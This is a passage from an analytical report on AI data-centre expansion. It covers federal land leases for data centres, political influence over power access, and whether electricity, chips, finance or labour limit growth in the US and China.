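|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio | SB Energy, owned by SoftBank | Partnership partly announced under a US–Japan trade deal | 10 GW | Completing the lease in August 2026 |
| Paducah, Kentucky | Brookfield for the data centre, NextEra for the power | Request for offers in November 2025 | 1.8 GW | Completing the lease in August 2026; construction due to finish in 2031 |
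| Savannah River, South Carolina | A group led by Amentum | Competition opened in September 2025 | 1 GW | Lease negotiations |
| Fort Bliss, Texas | Carlyle | Competition | 1,384 acres | Conditional choice in March 2026; first operation planned for fiscal 2027 |
| Dugway Proving Ground, Utah | CyrusOne | Competition | 1,201 acres | Conditional choice in March 2026; first operation planned for fiscal 2029 |

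None of these companies is a frontier lab. Brookfield and Carlyle are investment firms, Amentum is an engineering contractor, and CyrusOne runs data centres for other companies. Amentum's data centre partner, DC BLOX, is another operator. They would rent out the space, so a lab could benefit without winning anything from the government.

The leases are also less final than some announcements suggest. The U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* describes exclusive negotiations in which the lease terms are not yet settled. MeriTalk's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center Project* reports the same for Savannah River, where the developers plan to start with gas and later switch to nuclear power.

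Other sites have attracted less interest or lost official support. In Oak Ridge, the Energy Department invited proposals for two parcels, then rejected those it received. Pounds reports in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* that the department preferred to concentrate on Portsmouth and Paducah and gave no other reason. The two surrounding counties have adopted two-year bans on data centres, but these don't apply within the city of Oak Ridge. In Idaho, the department offered about 44,000 acres and gave priority to projects with new power sources, according to its announcement, *Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects*.

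The Air Force offered land for data centres at five bases. Nobody submitted a proposal for the site at Arnold Air Force Base in Tennessee by the May deadline, according to Miller's *Notification of AI Data Center No Proposal*. Land is a small part of a data centre's cost, so land on a base isn't worth much without a large power supply.

The Army seems to have drawn that conclusion. In November 2026 it offered 25-year leases at nine bases, and this time it will reject any proposal for a data centre without a power plant, but will accept one for a power plant alone. Proposals are due by 18 January 2027. The Army had already made conditional power-plant awards at six eastern bases in September, according to Holland & Knight's *Army's New SCI RFP Invites Power And Data Center Lease Proposals* (2026).

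### Where government purchasing meets power

Military reactors may link purchasing and electricity, since the armed forces could buy nuclear power and share it with data centres on their bases. In May 2025 Trump ordered the Army to have a reactor running at an American base by 30 September 2028. The Army's Janus programme later picked nine possible bases for microreactors, which companies would own and operate.

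But these reactors are meant to keep a base running if the public grid fails, and each would produce no more than about 20 megawatts, so a one-gigawatt campus would need at least 50. Project Pele, a transportable military prototype, would produce only 1 to 5 megawatts. Fort Bragg, Fort Hood and Joint Base Lewis-McChord are both on the Janus list and in the Army's November offer of land, so a data centre might one day share a base with a military reactor. The first large data centres there would still need gas or the grid.

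The Army's leases connect purchasing and power more directly, because the Army is in effect using land to buy computing. Developers at Fort Bliss and Dugway get land in exchange for giving the Army access to computing power, according to *Army plans to host new commercial data centers* (Nieberg, 2026).

The November offer goes further by giving first preference to data centres that can handle classified work, according to National Law Review's *U.S. Army Seeks Power Generation and Data Center Development at Nine Bases* (2026). A lab approved for classified networks would be a natural tenant. Anthropic, which the Pentagon excludes from its systems, would be an unlikely tenant for a secure building, but it might still be able to rent ordinary commercial space on the same base.

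The Air Force keeps the two purposes more separate. Inside Defense's *Air Force planning to lease land at bases* reports that data centres on its bases would be mainly for commercial use, though the Air Force might buy some services from them. Developers would pay for the land in cash or in kind. If a developer built its own power source, the base would have first claim on that power during a grid failure, according to Arnold Air Force Base's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Frequently Asked Questions*. A lab that rented space there might therefore lose power when it most needed an independent supply.

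No announced lease gives a frontier lab land or electricity in return for supplying AI models. The government has linked computing to land, but its contracts for Claude, ChatGPT and similar models remain separate.

### Has politics moved a company in the queue?

Portsmouth is the strongest candidate for a case of political favour. The Department of Energy (2026) says Japan will provide $33.3 billion for 9.2 gigawatts of gas power there as part of Trump's trade agreement, and doesn't mention any competition for the deal. In August OpenAI leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SoftBank's SB Energy. This is very probably the same project, since the owner and size match. SoftBank is also OpenAI's partner in Stargate, which the companies announced at the White House. If the campus opens as planned, a trade negotiation will have helped OpenAI get more power than all its sites had at the end of 2025.

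However, this doesn't show that officials chose OpenAI over a rival. SB Energy also made promises that a government would want from any developer, including to build 10 gigawatts of generation and pay for $4.2 billion of transmission work with the utility AEP Ohio. SB Energy says the data centre will stand on about 2,700 acres of private land next to the federal site, though the Energy Department describes a lease of federal land for the campus. Because the project adds generation, it isn't simply taking another company's electricity, although it does compete for turbines and construction workers.

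Politicians were involved at Paducah too. Kentucky congressman Andy Barr said he had "personally advocated" with Wright for the project, quoted in the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026). Members of Congress routinely lobby for investment at home. Barr may have helped Paducah, but he had no named AI company to favour, because Brookfield was still looking for companies to use the space when Wright announced the project.

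States can help a particular company more directly. Mississippi's agreement on temporary turbines let SpaceX bypass the queue without moving anyone else back, and other states might offer similar terms to attract a project of that size.

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic has produced no visible sign that officials restricted the company's access to electricity. Anthropic kept adding capacity after February 2026, including at Amazon's New Carlisle campus and SpaceX's Colossus sites, and none of the federal orders on electricity singles it out. This is fairly weak evidence, because utilities seldom discuss their customers, and a delay caused by political pressure could look like any other delay. But Anthropic's suppliers hold most of its grid connections, so to slow the company down this way, officials would have had to obstruct Amazon, Google or SpaceX, all of which the government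 relies on for other work.

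## Is electricity the limit that matters most?

New data centres in the United States often wait longest for electricity, but advanced chips and memory are also scarce. Some AI companies have more trouble finding customers or credit than power. China has plenty of electricity but too few advanced chips.

### What makes a limit binding

A binding limit is the input whose increase would raise a company's output soonest. Suppose a lab has 500,000 chips on the way, sites that can power 400,000 and money for 700,000. It can run only the smallest of these numbers:

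> chips running = the smallest of: chips delivered; power available ÷ power per chip; money available ÷ cost per chip

If a lab has 500,000 chips that each need two kilowatts, but only enough electricity to run 400,000 of them, electricity is the limit. Another 100,000 chips would sit in a warehouse, but another 200 megawatts would let the lab run all the chips it already has. After that, more power wouldn't help until the lab got more chips.

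The main limit depends on the company and the year. In May 2026 Anthropic had more customers than it could serve, while SpaceX had more working chips than it needed for Grok and rented some out. Almost anyone with enough money can order a power plant for 2031, but nobody can add one by next month. Much of the disagreement about electricity is between people who are thinking about different years.

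### The case that power binds

In late 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on a podcast with OpenAI's Sam Altman that his company had "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in", TechRadar reported. He said Microsoft had enough chips but too few "warm shells", meaning buildings with power and cooling ready. The remark is good evidence because Microsoft can afford almost any electricity on sale and gains nothing obvious by admitting to idle chips. But Nadella described the problem as getting "the builds done fast enough close to power", so slow construction was part of it.

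Officials and grid operators describe a similar shortage. Energy Secretary Chris Wright told a conference in San Diego that utilities "can't get enough power" for data centres, according to Energy Intelligence's *US Grid Constraints Dent Data Center Demand Outlook*. PJM fell short of its capacity requirement in July 2026. In *Powering AI*, Webster and Willey (2026) call electricity "already a bottleneck" for American data centres. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, calls electricity the "most acutely binding constraint" on the country's computing capacity. However, that paper starts from this claim and doesn't test it against other possible constraints.

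Many of these complaints are about delivery. Gillett (2026) argues in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* that America has the electricity but can't get it to where data centres need it. In *Thinking fast, building slow*, the insurer Allianz agrees that generating capacity isn't the critical bottleneck, though it expects data centres to absorb nearly half of the capacity the country plans to add. If the problem is missing power lines, a company can get around it by generating its own electricity.

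### Epoch AI's case that companies can buy their way out

Epoch AI has become less worried about power. In April 2025 it estimated that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need 2 million chips, $200 billion and 9 gigawatts, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. Epoch AI thought companies could probably get the chips and the money, but no existing industrial facility used that much power. By December it had argued in the newsletter *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* that power is less of a bottleneck than people think.

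Ostrovsky restated the argument in July 2026. American electricity generation stagnated for decades because demand did, and real prices have stayed roughly flat since the early 2000s. Supply should therefore grow once customers pay for it. AI companies can pay, because electricity costs far less than the chips it runs. Ostrovsky estimates that American AI data centres could need 100 gigawatts by 2030 if the trend continues, compared with the 120 gigawatts that all American industry used on average in 2025.

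The table shows where the power might come from. The figure for flexible use is Ostrovsky's, and the others come from Financial Express's *US faces AI power crunch*.

| Source | Possible supply | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Natural gas | About 94 GW planned through 2035 | Manufacturers deliver enough turbines |
| Solar | 43.4 GW planned for 2026 | New lines reach the data centres |
| Batteries | 24 GW planned for 2026 | Something else supplies long nights |
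| Flexible use | 76 GW of spare grid capacity | Data centres cut their load at peak times |

The grid could serve another 76 gigawatts without new plants if data centres cut their yearly energy use by 0.25%, all during the hours of highest demand. That cut equals shutting down completely for 22 hours a year, or running at half power for 44. But 76 gigawatts is a national total, and spare capacity in one state doesn't help a data centre in another if the lines between them are full.

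Companies have already found a lot of power. In *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*, Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2025) say that their company, SemiAnalysis, correctly forecast that American AI power demand would grow from about 3 gigawatts in 2023 to over 28 by 2026. They were judging their own forecast with a year still to go, but growth on anything like that scale is hard to reconcile with a fixed limit on power.

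Going from 28 gigawatts to 100 by 2030 would require adding 18 gigawatts a year, about twice the recent pace. The planned gas plants would add roughly nine gigawatts a year, some of which other customers will use. Epoch AI's case therefore also depends on solar, batteries and flexible use.

Solar can supply a lot of energy, but not always when it is needed. If the panels planned for 2026 average a quarter of their maximum output, they will produce an average of about 11 gigawatts over the year, more than the 8.6-gigawatt increase the government expects in average American consumption in 2026. But if the new batteries can run at full output for four hours, they could power only about seven one-gigawatt sites through a 14-hour winter night, even if they supplied nobody else.

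### Turbines, permits and neighbours

Manufacturers typically take two to four years to deliver a large gas turbine and one to three years for a large transformer, according to Foley & Lardner's *The Great Power Up*. A turbine ordered in December 2026 should therefore arrive between late 2028 and late 2030, soon enough for much of the growth Epoch AI expects this decade but too late for a lab that wants another gigawatt in 2027.

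Money can also do more for one company than for the industry. When Anthropic took over another company's generator orders, it gained a place in the queue that a different company could have had. The total supply grows only when manufacturers make more generators. American tariffs make the shortage worse because the government has exempted computers but not wires, transformers or batteries, according to Apricitas' *America's Electricity Gap*.

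Companies can't always buy permission to build either. Texas has attracted some of the largest AI sites because it has plenty of gas and relatively light regulation. But on 21 September 2026 its governor, Greg Abbott, halted new state permits for data centres until regulators assess their effect on the grid and water supply. More than 470 gigawatts of data centres and other large users were then waiting to connect in Texas. That is nearly five times Ostrovsky's figure for all American AI in 2030, so much of it must be speculative. The halt could still delay serious projects. Voters elsewhere also rejected data centres in nearly every local ballot on them in November.

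CSIS's *Power Access for AI* objects that no framework rewards large users for cutting their demand when power is scarce. That is becoming less true, since the central plains grid now has an interruptible service and other grids have proposed similar ones. eWeek's *AI Data Center Power Demand Is Testing the Grid* reports a more lasting objection from advisers to the Energy Department, who found that flexibility can ease strain on the grid but doesn't remove the need for firm power. Ostrovsky concedes that data centres would already use power flexibly if it were easy.

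Epoch AI is probably right that electricity won't stop American AI from growing through 2030, and Nadella was right that it was holding Microsoft back in late 2025. Companies can buy more power, but often not in the year they want it.

### Chips and memory

Advanced chips need high-bandwidth memory, which is fast memory stacked close to the processor. If the chips or the memory arrive late, a lab can't use its electricity supply. TechRadar reports in *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x* that prices of AI chips and ordinary computer memory have soared. It expects new factories and supply chains to ease the shortage by late 2027 or early 2028. It also mentions a June report by the research firm Gartner that growth in power demand could halt new data centre construction by 2030.

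If both forecasts are right, chips and memory may limit growth for another year or so, and power will matter more afterwards. The article's headline claim that demand exceeds supply tenfold is wrong because it treats Howden's growth rates of 19% and 2% as amounts of power.

Shortages of chips and electricity partly hide each other. When chips arrive late, a late grid connection does less harm, and the power shortage becomes obvious only once the chips are there. A site that can't get more power can also do more computing by switching to more efficient chips.

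### Money and electricians

America's biggest technology companies are spending an amount equal to about 2% of the country's economic output on computing clusters in 2026, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). In June, Epoch AI calculated that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter (*AI data centers*). After that, the five companies together would have to borrow, sell shares or use savings to keep building at that rate.

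So far, investors have been willing to fund AI companies. Epoch AI concluded from Anthropic's borrowing that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for frontier AI, and Anthropic's share sale three months later supports that. OpenAI may find it harder to raise money, given its large orders and nearly flat revenue. Finance can also become the binding limit much faster than electricity, because lenders can change their minds in a week, while power plants take years to build or wear out.

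Skilled workers are also in short supply. The Washington Examiner opinion article *America has the chips. Here’s what it’s missing in race with China* cites 81,000 openings for electricians a year. Many of those openings replace people who retire or change jobs, so the figure doesn't measure unmet need. But the Abilene campus alone had around 3,000 construction workers in July 2025, and companies are building many such sites at once. The same electricians can wire a data centre or a substation, so a shortage of them may look like a shortage of power to outsiders.

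### Do better algorithms reduce the need for power?

Algorithmic progress lowers the computing needed for a given result, as Kaplan's figures for the 2026 Claude models suggest.

Whether more efficient AI lowers a lab's total power use depends on how much more customers use it. If a task needs a tenth of the computing it used to, total computing halves when customers run five times as many tasks and doubles when they run twenty times as many. Economists call the second outcome a rebound effect, and it has happened with AI so far. Allianz reports that the cost of inference has fallen 280-fold since 2022 and that efficiency gains haven't offset the resulting growth in demand.

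The best-known example came in early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that had cost far less to train than rival American models. American AI companies were alarmed at first, but Latitude Media reported that within months the alarm had faded and training new models was taking more energy.

Labs can also use the savings for research. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a member of Google DeepMind's Gemini team, who guessed that the programme would be "maybe five times faster with 10 times more compute". That implies doubling the compute would speed up progress by about 60%, compared with 37% in Greenblatt's model. It's one person's guess, but at either rate, a lab has good reason to spend its savings on more experiments.

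Better algorithms probably won't solve the industry's power problem while demand keeps growing this fast, but they can help a lab catch up with a rival that has more electricity.

### China has the power but not the chips

*Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) compares China with the main Western economies and their partners at each layer of the AI industry, and finds that China leads in energy but the Western group dominates semiconductors and cloud computing. David Fishman, an expert on Chinese electricity, told Fortune (2025) that China's electricity demand grows each year by more than Germany's entire consumption. Epoch AI estimates that 30 gigawatts of AI data centres would need about 2.5% of China's generating capacity, compared with 5% of America's. China also builds power plants quickly, including nuclear reactors.

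The Chinese chipmaker Huawei is far behind Nvidia, partly because it can't get enough high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly three times to nine. The gap in total computing, which is the product of the two, would fall from roughly 200 times to 100. The Council on Foreign Relations similarly finds that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's output by 2027 wouldn't bring it to half of Nvidia's.

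Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is an example of what this shortage means for one site. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that it had 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's largest site. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) follows its construction through satellite images and company disclosures, which allows a rough comparison:

| | Horinger | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
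| Work began | October 2023 | March 2025 |
| IT power in autumn 2026 | 170 MW | 1,246 MW |
| Computing capacity (H100 equivalents) | 81,000 | About 1.2 million |
| Capacity per megawatt | Nearly 500 | Nearly 1,000 |

Horinger needs about twice as much electricity for the same computing. Huawei can tolerate this where power is plentiful, so electricity partly makes up for less efficient chips, but it can't make up for a shortage of chips. Colossus 2 started 17 months later and has about seven times as much IT power, even though companies in its country complain much more about electricity.

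About 76% of the racks in the Horinger area are in use. The empty ones suggest that operators have space but lack chips, the reverse of Nadella's problem, though the figure covers the whole district and some operators may lack customers instead. The slow growth of Huawei's own site is stronger evidence of a chip shortage, since a chipmaker should be able to supply itself first. But Huawei may prefer to sell its chips, and one site can't represent all of China.

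Newer Huawei chips will help only gradually. Epoch AI expects another building to open at Horinger in February 2028 with about 76,000 Ascend 950DT chips, equal to roughly 37,000 H100s. DeepSeek reportedly plans to install at least 160,000 of the same chips elsewhere in Inner Mongolia (Channel Insider, *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center*, 2026). By the same conversion, they would equal about 78,000 H100s, less than 5% of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

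The chip shortage has hurt China's models less than one might expect. Dan Wang estimates in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that the United States has roughly seven times China's computing capacity but its labs lead by only six to nine months. Goujon and colleagues rate the two sides' models as equal. Chinese labs have evidently used their limited computing capacity well, but however efficiently they train models, they would still struggle to serve as many customers as American labs do.

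### How to tell which limit binds

If power is the main limit on growth, several things should look different from a world in which chips are:

| Sign | If power is the limit | If chips are the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Idle equipment | Chips wait in storage for a site | Powered racks stand empty |
| Ready sites | Buyers pay far more than the land and equipment cost | Buyers pay little more than cost |
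| Chip prices | Working chips are expensive to rent, but new ones are easy to buy | Both are expensive |
| Late openings | Finished buildings wait for electricity | Sites with electricity wait for equipment |

Nadella's remark, now about a year old, is still the clearest report of idle chips. Companies seldom reveal how many chips they have in storage. They have continued to switch on larger sites, so power shortages may have slowed the largest companies' growth but haven't stopped it.

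Prices of ready sites are usually private, but the British trade in land with grid connections and Anthropic's reported generator purchase suggest that buyers place a high value on getting power early.

High rents for working chips are harder to interpret, because they show that finished capacity is scarce but not whether the shortage is of power or chips. SpaceX says new computing capacity pays for itself in under a year, and *AI wars*, an opinion column in Hindustan Times, describes Elon Musk as selling computing to other labs "at a steep markup". But new chips and memory have also become much more expensive, which wouldn't happen if power were the only shortage, so both power and chips currently seem scarce.

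Late openings are common, but their causes are often unclear. Nscale blames the grid for the delay at Loughton, but Meta hasn't publicly explained the slow growth of Prometheus. One building at Horinger, in China, was nearly complete in February 2025, apart from some cooling towers, but didn't start running until about May 2026. China has ample electricity, yet the building still sat idle for about 15 months. A late opening is therefore good evidence of a power shortage only when someone involved confirms that power was the cause.
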